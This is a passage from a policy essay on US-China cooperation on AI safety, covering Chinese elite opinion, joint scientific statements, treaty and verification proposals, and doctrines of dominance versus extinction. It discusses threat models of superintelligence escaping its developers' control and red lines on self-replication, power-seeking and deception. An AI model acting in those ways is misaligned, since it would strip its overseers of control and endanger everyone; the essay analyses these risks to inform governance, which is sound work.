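Qing's proposed remedies are modest, and they are a better guide to policy than the warning. Qing wants states to set safety red lines and develop tools for detecting risks and responding to emergencies, but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because a full consensus is out of reach, Qing would have countries build trust by starting with low-sensitivity subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects would barely count on the ladder of engagement, because they use AI to deal with dangers other than AI itself. Qing also criticises "individual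 countries" for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs, and blames this for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. Zhong had earlier been blunter, writing that the answer to the risk was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI.

The journal described the danger without proposing to slow down, so it did not contradict the foreign ministry's rejection of an American proposal to do so. The article is good evidence that the Party now allows its members to read about AI as a threat to human survival, but poor evidence that Beijing would accept limits on Chinese development in return for American ones.

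The article in the Party's own journal, which is built around Xi's speech and addressed to Chinese officials, may still matter more than any statement signed abroad. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in climate change for themselves, with a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority in China instead of a foreign demand. The article could be an early sign of such a change, but it could also have appeared without anything further happening.

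### What do students at China's leading universities think?

In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua, the two most prestigious universities in China (Corvino and Li, 2024, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*). They recruited participants through "Treehole", an online platform at each university that only current students can use, and paid each student 3 to 20 yuan.

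When shown the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7% of the students disagreed, 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. The result suggests that most of these students saw safety as a shared problem, and it is often useful to people who argue that China wants to cooperate. But it measures a belief about what safety requires, not support for a policy. The statement also doesn't specify a form of cooperation, so a student who wanted an annual seminar and one who wanted a treaty would both have disagreed with it. A student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed.

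When Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% did not, and 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. Half expected AI to become more intelligent than people one day.

American adults also ranked AI last in a nearly identical question from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so the low ranking is not unique to China. The students took the danger more seriously when asked about AI alone. They chose existential risk second among the AI risks that concerned them most, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Many seem to have thought that extinction would be among the worst things AI could do, but that something else was more likely to cause it.

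Chinese and American opinion differed more over a pause. Of the students, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 35% supported one. In American polls, between 51% and 61% supported a pause, depending on the pollster and the wording. In an earlier survey by Zeng Yi's research centre in Beijing, only 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the letter Zeng signed had called for. But 91% of them wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. In the student survey, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

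A Chinese respondent could therefore see American cooperation as necessary for safety, trust the state to regulate the technology, and still want development to continue at full speed. This combination is close to the Chinese government's position, and it is also where the survey is least reliable. The students answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li warn that fear of the authorities may have led some to give acceptable answers. They single out the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as the two with political implications, and the majority agreed with the government on both. Regulation is also popular in the United States, which makes that result easier to believe, but there is no similar support for the 60.7% result on cooperation.

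Students are also not researchers, although some will become researchers or officials. A survey by Zeng's centre is closer to the profession because it covered students and scholars in AI-related fields. Corvino and Li report that 76% of respondents thought "strong AI" could be achieved, and most of them thought this would not happen before 2050. The centre defined strong AI to include both human-level AI and superintelligence, so the answers can't be used to test the idea that Chinese developers believe in human-level AI but not superintelligence. Corvino and Li also report nothing from the survey about the United States. The nearest evidence on that subject is Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, in which machine-learning researchers with Chinese degrees gave more importance to managing the US-China rivalry than others did. All of these surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026.

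### What have Chinese and Western researchers signed together?

The most sustained joint effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The participants have published a statement after each meeting, and many of them have also signed other joint texts.

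| Text | What the signatories or authors asked for | From China, among others | From elsewhere, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | Developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety; governments to register models above certain levels of capability | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Red lines on self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
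| Venice statement, September 2024 | Agreements to prepare for emergencies; safety assurances from developers; independent research on verification | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Shared research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release | Xue, Zhang | Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Safety assurances before release; red lines that others can verify; investment in systems that are safe by design | Yao | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
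| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |

The texts differ a great deal in what they would demand of governments. The Singapore Consensus is the easiest to accept because it concerns research and restricts nobody. It looks for work that rivals could share out of self-interest, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety, so it is on the second rung of the ladder. The Venice statement is on the fourth rung because the participants wanted scientists to develop ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety.

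The Beijing statement's first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Fang's second rule is almost the same, and he presented it to a Chinese audience more than two years later as a principle of his own. This overlap makes it slightly less likely that Chinese scientists accepted the red line just to please their foreign guests. How much the red line would slow laboratories down depends on what counts as approval. If starting an automated research run counts as approving every change the system makes to itself during that run, laboratories in both countries could comply without changing much.

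The Statement on Superintelligence in effect calls for the strongest form of cooperation, because a prohibition would bind both countries until others judged that the conditions had been met. But it is only one sentence long, and leaves out who would enforce the ban and what should happen if one country carried on. By signing it, Yao and Zhang, two of China's most senior computer scientists, opposed the stated goal of the leading American laboratories. It isn't clear from their signatures what either would offer the United States in return for a halt, or whether they expect their own government to agree to one.

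Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024) that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying abilities. Four of the paper's 25 authors, including Yao, Zhang and Xue, worked at Chinese institutions. Anca Dragan, another co-author, signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later as a Google DeepMind employee.

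Yao, Zhang and Xue appear repeatedly among the signatories, as do Bengio and Russell, so the six documents are far from six independent expressions of Chinese opinion. Bengio and Hinton, two of the best-known Western signatories, work in Canada rather than the United States. Almost all of the people in the table were academics when they signed. None of the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI was among the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence when it appeared. The joint texts record an agreement between senior scientists, most of whom do not control a frontier laboratory in China or the United States.

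Less conspicuous exchanges have gone on for longer. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of track two dialogue since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The results include three reports on AI terminology. The two governments might need such reports before they could define a red line, since they cannot agree on whether to call their subject "AI" or "SI". Xiao writes that the wider set of expert dialogues has covered loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and confidence-building, and that in her experience many experts on both sides share similar concerns. People who distrust such dialogues are unlikely to attend, so the agreement she observed may be stronger than agreement among experts at large.

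### Can outsiders take these statements at face value?

Chinese researchers work under political constraints that their American colleagues do not face. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes strict controls on the media, academia, expression and online content, and a state that consistently stops independent organising. More than 1,100 employees of Chinese AI companies could hardly publish an open letter asking their government to prepare to slow the industry. A scientist whose views embarrassed Beijing might never be allowed to attend a dialogue abroad, and foreign organisers naturally invite people already worried about AI risk. On this account, Western readers hear from a few approved researchers who tell them what they want to hear, while Chinese laboratories carry on as before.

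The suspicion is strongest when the message suits Beijing and the audience is foreign. Xiao's essay, written in English, praises China's openness to dialogue and asks Washington to change its attitude. *Beyond the AI race*, an English opinion piece from CISS, the same Tsinghua centre, does likewise. It names loss of control among the risks of frontier AI, but contrasts an American race for supremacy with China's efforts to share the technology. Xiao may well be sincere, and her point about accidents and attacks is good whoever makes it. But a Chinese expert who thought Beijing was the main obstacle to cooperation could not safely write the opposite essay, so readers cannot learn much from the absence of such essays.

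The warnings about superintelligence are harder to explain in this way, because they have also reached Chinese readers. On 9 January, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a discussion in Chinese between Zeng and one of its commentators, *Why Is the World Paying Attention to Superintelligence?* (2026). China Daily published English excerpts five weeks later as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "better slow than sorry" in the headline and a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. A Chinese-language report on AI risk by scholars at Fudan University cites the Chinese version of the Statement on Superintelligence alongside the 2023 pause letter. *Qiushi* is written for readers in China, and Fang was addressing a Chinese conference.

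Some of these people have also gone further than their government. Yao and Zhang backed a prohibition on superintelligence, while the foreign ministry would not consider even a slowdown. If Beijing had been using them to deliver its message abroad, it would presumably have chosen a message it was willing to repeat. Their seniority probably gives them more freedom to speak than most, so their willingness to do so is little evidence of what a young engineer at Zhipu or DeepSeek thinks.

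Researchers who speak with official approval can still influence policy in such a system. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and that scientists and other intellectuals help to inspire and frame it, so their commentary offers clues to what the government may do next. If this is right, Yao's and Zeng's places in the leadership of CnAISDA matter at least as much as their signatures, because officials who want advice on loss of control are likely to ask them. By the same reasoning, the company leaders who describe self-improvement as the next big trend, and who have products to show, also have influence.

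## What agreements do researchers propose, and could they work?

Some researchers have tried to work out the details that the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open. Their proposals range from an agenda for talks to a full draft treaty. The modest proposals could start now but would not slow any developer down, while the ambitious ones might hold back the largest training runs for several years if both governments were determined to make them work. So far neither government is, and most of the technology for checking compliance is not ready.

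### Talks and shared research

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already have similar views. They compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly government policies and company papers, and graded how far the two sides agreed on each risk and each way of governing AI. They found strong agreement on the danger of unreliable systems, and moderate agreement on cybersecurity and on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

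They recommend that the two governments discuss which of these capabilities to test for and how to keep advanced models from non-state groups. Standards bodies could work on the reliability of commercial products, and companies on labelling AI-generated content. Experts in track two dialogues could compare ideas on registering large models and on using AI to make AI safer.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects two countries agree on are not always the ones they most need to discuss. They found only some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control. Most treaty proposals would restrict the chips and data that go into AI, but agreement on this was weak. The team collected its documents in April 2024. Since then, an executive order by President Biden that was among the American documents has been rescinded, and *Qiushi* has published its warning about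 human survival. The team's list is therefore more useful as a starting agenda than as a guide to what the two governments agree on today.

Joint research is harder to arrange safely than talks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge a project by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than one's own side.
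- It could expose sensitive information.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

By these criteria, they find that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be the best areas for rivals to cooperate on. Testing models for weapons-related abilities is more sensitive, because the tests can draw on national security secrets. The two governments might still agree on which abilities to test for without showing each other the tests.

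Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Scientists also cooperate without waiting for their governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers.

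The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could carry more than warnings. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two countries notify each other before their largest training runs. Each would also give the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential systems, covering their purpose, abilities and data centre locations, but not their weights or algorithms. This would require little of either government and would give both practice in exchanging the kind of information that a stronger agreement would need.

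### A treaty with the power to pause

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and drew up a conditional treaty, which would let developers keep building larger models as long as inspectors found the risk acceptable. The researchers think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would set a threshold for the computation used in training. They would examine every model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing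 power each customer used.

This agreement differs from the conditional slowdown on the fifth rung of the ladder because a pause would depend on what inspectors found in a particular model, not on whether the other country was also slowing down.

Most proposals in the review rely on a computation threshold, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers and more computation usually produces a more capable model. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models that pose systemic risk at 10²⁵, the top of that range.

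Inspectors would also struggle to decide when to order a pause. The British institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. These evaluations also cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a novice trying to make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, therefore wants tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

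When rivals agree to test AI models, who does the testing matters as much as which tests they use. Deep access to a model may require a security clearance, so each institute might be able to examine only models made in its own country. The US and Chinese governments would then each have to trust the other country's institute to judge that country's models, and both institutes would be under pressure to go easy on their own leading companies. An international body could inspect data centres, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, but neither government would readily give it deep access to its best model.

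### A joint laboratory

Other researchers would end the race by letting only one laboratory build the most powerful systems. Tolga Bilge has proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that alone could develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium the sole right to develop models above 10²⁴. Both institutions would be international, not run by the United States and China alone, but neither could end the race if either country stayed out.

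Such a laboratory could take its time over safety because it would have no competitor. It would also do badly on all four of Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, because its purpose would be to build advanced AI jointly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a successful laboratory could become powerful compared with any single member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it.

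ITER, the international fusion project in which rival powers share the costs, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on course to overtake it. Slow progress might be welcome in a joint laboratory for superintelligence, but the laboratory would fail in its purpose if others overtook it. To prevent that, governments would have to stop everyone else from training large models, which would require the same limits and inspections as a treaty without a laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues decided against exempting an international laboratory from their proposed treaty.

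### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most demanding proposal. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, even if that takes decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first, only these two would sit on its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision, including those of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing the agreement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

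The rules for training a new model would depend on its size:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², no one would need permission.

Companies have already released models trained with more computation than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

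Within 120 days, every country would have to move large groups of chips into declared facilities. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Members would also ban research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

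Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

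These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were against Iraq and Iran, which had none. For the two countries that matter most, the agreement would depend on each government believing that superintelligence would endanger its own people, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough yet.

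### Could either side cheat?

Each government would suspect the other of hiding a project. To prove otherwise, a country would have to reveal where its chips were and show that they were not training a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this and estimates how close each is to being usable.

| Method | What it could establish | What it still needs |
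|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centre | Access to the site; could begin immediately |
| Location checks on the chip | Roughly where a chip is, from how quickly it answers distant servers | Better protection against tampering |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | A data centre's records of its activity are true | Computers that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together | Small changes to existing equipment, and access to the site |
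| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing its declared work, without revealing secrets | Up to two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to existing chips |
| Locked-down evaluations | Inspectors are testing the right model, and neither side sees the other's data | Chips that can resist a capable state |

Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think countries could verify many agreements fairly soon, because inspectors with access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. This is a good reply to people who consider verification impossible, but relying on inspectors makes the political problem harder. The less the technology can do, the more access Chinese inspectors would need to American data centres, and American inspectors to Chinese ones.

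Both teams worry about hidden computing. Very large data centres are hard to conceal because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so 1,000 would take about 12 days if they worked together equally well. A country could therefore exceed the limit with a data centre that its rival might never find.

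However, one undetected violation would not necessarily be a disaster, because the limit is low enough that a cheat could go well past it and still be far from the largest models. The same thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report a training run. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. China's growing chip industry complicates this, since inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories too.

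Secret research would be harder to find than secret chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice who had changed jobs. They also propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. An American engineer would probably find it easier to report a secret project than a Chinese engineer would, so this safeguard might benefit Beijing more than Washington. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

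A more basic weakness of the draft is that inspectors could make a surprise visit to a suspected site only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. An agreement designed for governments that distrust each other should not let a country suspected of a violation refuse an inspection, even though a veto would look very suspicious and each country would still have its satellites and spies.

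### What if training becomes cheaper?

A limit on computation becomes less effective as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which inspectors get involved. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in efficiency at about 400% a year, which would produce the same drop in about three years.

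Scher and colleagues propose the research ban to address this problem, although they dislike restricting science. Without the ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually people's home computers. This is a coherent reason for what sounds like the most extreme part of their proposal. Anyone who accepts the limit on training but rejects the research ban would need to explain how the limit could last.

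The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues may already be harder to enforce than when they wrote it. As of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing faster progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, a company could use its existing models to look for better training methods, and inspectors would need to know what it was using them for. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require much more invasive checks.

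### Secrets and the American lead

Inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. Inspectors would examine all the code and data for a medium-sized training run before approving it. To protect these secrets, Scher and colleagues would keep the material on site, log every access to it and forbid inspectors from removing anything. They would also give inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. Slow connections between chips would help too, because inspectors can check the cables without reading any code.

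These precautions would protect better against theft by an individual inspector than by either government, because the technical body would have to share everything it received with both governments. Scher and colleagues concede that leaks are a real drawback. A stolen training method would be less useful while nobody could legally use it in a larger model, but it would still be very useful to a country that planned to abandon the agreement.

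They also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they argue that the lead is too short to provide safety. They think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the gap at around seven months. People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable see little value in reaching it a few months before China. Those who think the United States could control it, and who fear a Chinese system more, have no reason to accept this argument.

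The loss might also be smaller than it sounds, because American companies could keep using their best existing models and Chinese companies could not train larger ones to overtake them. But China would gain better access to hardware, because members could normally sell AI chips to one another. The agreement would therefore end most American restrictions on selling chips to China, although Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking machines. This conflicts with Amodei's wish to maintain export controls, but it gives Beijing a reason to sign, which his own plan lacks.

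### When should an agreement end?

Governments will be reluctant to accept limits without knowing when they would be lifted. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the limits until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and broadly agree on how to align a superintelligence. The arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined mostly have time limits or rules for countries that want to leave early, and none has a test of this kind.

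It is hard to find a test for lifting the limits that is both meaningful and easy to check. A fixed date is clear, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. A period without accidents is also easy to verify, but the agreement itself could be the reason there were none, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause one deliberately. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate guide, but it is difficult to measure. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them got it to give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

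Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A country could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to construct a large data centre.

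The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues proposes an agreement of unlimited duration, with 12 months' notice to withdraw. The two designs differ most in what happens when the United States and China disagree. Under Finke's, either country could let the limits expire by refusing an extension, and developers who expected this would spend the last year preparing to race. Under the MIRI draft, either could keep the limits in place by vetoing any change, even after the danger had passed. A government that fears being trapped would find Finke's terms much easier to sign, but people who think alignment could take decades would consider five years far too short.

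### Two countries, several or one

An agreement between two countries is quicker to negotiate than a wider one. The campaign group PauseAI proposes starting with the United States and China, then bringing in the European Union. But Scher and colleagues expect that if only these two countries stopped AI development, another would catch up within a couple of years. A bilateral deal would also depend on companies elsewhere, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them.

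Multilateral designs give other countries a say and a reason to join. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, in which many states accept broad duties first and settle the details later, as they did on climate change. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and would build on voluntary agreements among existing bodies. Adding members makes an agreement fairer but slower to change, a serious drawback when training methods improve every few months. The MIRI draft avoids some of this delay by letting many countries join but leaving decisions to a council of two countries, though governments left off the council might resent that.

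Others would start with domestic regulation. In his 2025 paper, published before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Companies that volunteered for certification would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. He thought complete control over AI development was impossible, but that a country could still oversee the few companies at the frontier. He also argued for regulating companies instead of models, because thresholds for models quickly become outdated. Some thresholds that lawmakers had drafted earlier failed to cover reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after the first stage of training. The MIRI draft avoids that particular mistake by also counting later training.

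A domestic scheme does not require the United States to trust China, but if it is voluntary, it cannot stop a company that refuses to take part. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might manage without an international agreement, at least for a while, if export controls kept other countries well behind and companies protected their models from theft. This looked more plausible in 2024 than after the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the frontier.

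The United States could start with domestic measures without ruling out later cooperation with China. Before any agreement, it could track its own chips, audit its developers' security and make cloud companies identify large customers. These measures would make American companies easier to oversee now and give American negotiators something concrete to offer for inspection if China became willing to cooperate.

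## Why does fear of superintelligence lead some researchers to cooperation and others to competition?

Two researchers who agree that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and would be more powerful than any weapon can still give their governments opposite advice about China. One would open American data centres to Chinese inspectors in return for the same access in China, while the other would build more data centres.

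The argument for cooperation starts from the risk of losing control. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. If rushing makes that more likely, the United States and China share an interest in slowing down, even if they distrust each other.

The argument for competition is that a superintelligence might obey whoever builds it, so its owner could overpower every other country, perhaps permanently. On this view, losing the race would be intolerable, and a government would be reckless to slow down just because a rival promised to do the same.

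The arguments for cooperation and competition are compatible, because a superintelligence could be very hard to control and also give decisive power to anyone who controlled it. Someone who believes both has to judge which danger is worse and how the rival will behave.

### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power to shape events. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do, but it neither lets one country subdue the rest nor ends civilisation.

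Believers in dominance and believers in extinction both expect automated AI research to speed up progress sharply, and both think a superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. Amadori and colleagues trace the split between them to one assumption. Believers in dominance expect somebody to find a reliable way to control superintelligence in time, and believers in extinction do not. Their apparent disagreement about China may therefore rest on a technical forecast about controlling AI.

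The replacement doctrine can also lead to competition. If AI is an important but normal technology, a country should stay competitive in it as it would in any other, and a treaty on the scale of nuclear arms control would be out of proportion. Chinese company leaders who seem to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence hold a similar view.

A few experts fit one doctrine well: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fits dominance, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI fits extinction, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun fits replacement. Many others hedge. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's hope that democracies can turn superior AI into a "durable advantage", but also his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. They cite one strategy paper, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, as support for both the dominance and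 extinction doctrines. The doctrines are more useful as claims that a person can combine than as separate camps.

The four authors themselves urge governments to start coordinating before anyone knows which doctrine is right. They argue that if governments wait until the uncertainty clears, there may be too little time or goodwill left to build the institutions. One of the four, Andrea Miotti, helped devise the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium.

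### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner set out the competitive argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As an example of a decisive technological lead, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might suffice if progress were fast enough. He argued that even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

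He found this intolerable because a dictator might win. With robotic police and soldiers, a dictator would no longer have to worry about coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship that might once have fallen could become permanent. He also took China seriously as a contender when many in the industry did not. He thought it could make adequate chips, build power stations much faster than the United States, and steal American algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories.

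Aschenbrenner took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. He had spent the previous year working on alignment at OpenAI, and in *IIIc. Superalignment*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. He wrote "I am not a doomer" and doubted that misalignment was the biggest risk from AI, but he warned that "failure could easily be catastrophic".

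Aschenbrenner saw the danger of superintelligence as a further reason to get ahead. He argued, as Amodei later did, that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on alignment at the critical moment, which a two-month lead would not allow.

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that a government that feared losing control of superintelligence would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. It would therefore want an agreement but also be tempted to cheat on it. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little, but he argued that a secret superintelligence programme might give a country a decisive advantage. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear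 that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the technology, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits.

His plan depends on the United States having a comfortable lead. The more recent estimates put that lead at six or seven months, which is much closer to the tight race he feared than to the lead he wanted. He also assumed that a country close to defeat would accept a deal, though he acknowledged that it might instead attack while it still could.

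Someone can accept his view of the stakes without wanting to cut back on safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that anyone who believes in superintelligence should care a great deal about whether the free world gets it first, but argues that safety measures are too small a burden to decide the race. This may well be true of testing and better security, but it cannot be true of the slowdown that supporters of pacing have in mind, which would be long enough to use up the lead.

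### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), shares many of Aschenbrenner's fears but is much closer to favoring cooperation. He works at Anthropic and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He questions the common assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

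In his counterexample, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence before its rival, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should probably rush too, since winning both lowers the risk and gives it more say in the world that follows. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk that everyone dies, including the country's own people, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that.

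Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up does better to chase a hare. Each wants to do whatever the other does. Grace (2026) makes a related argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may be a mistake even for a purely selfish country. Carlsmith warns that distrust can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. A government that says its rival will obviously defect, and so defects first, gives the rival a good reason to do the same.

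Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is a stag hunt. One of the governments may not believe in the danger, in which case it will rush whatever its rival does and see no point in a treaty. Even if both countries limited their chips, they could keep racing in secret to develop better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks that limits on computing power could still hold for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

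Slowing down also has drawbacks, because people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity remains exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75%. Given these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to meet this threshold easily, but is much less sure about decades.

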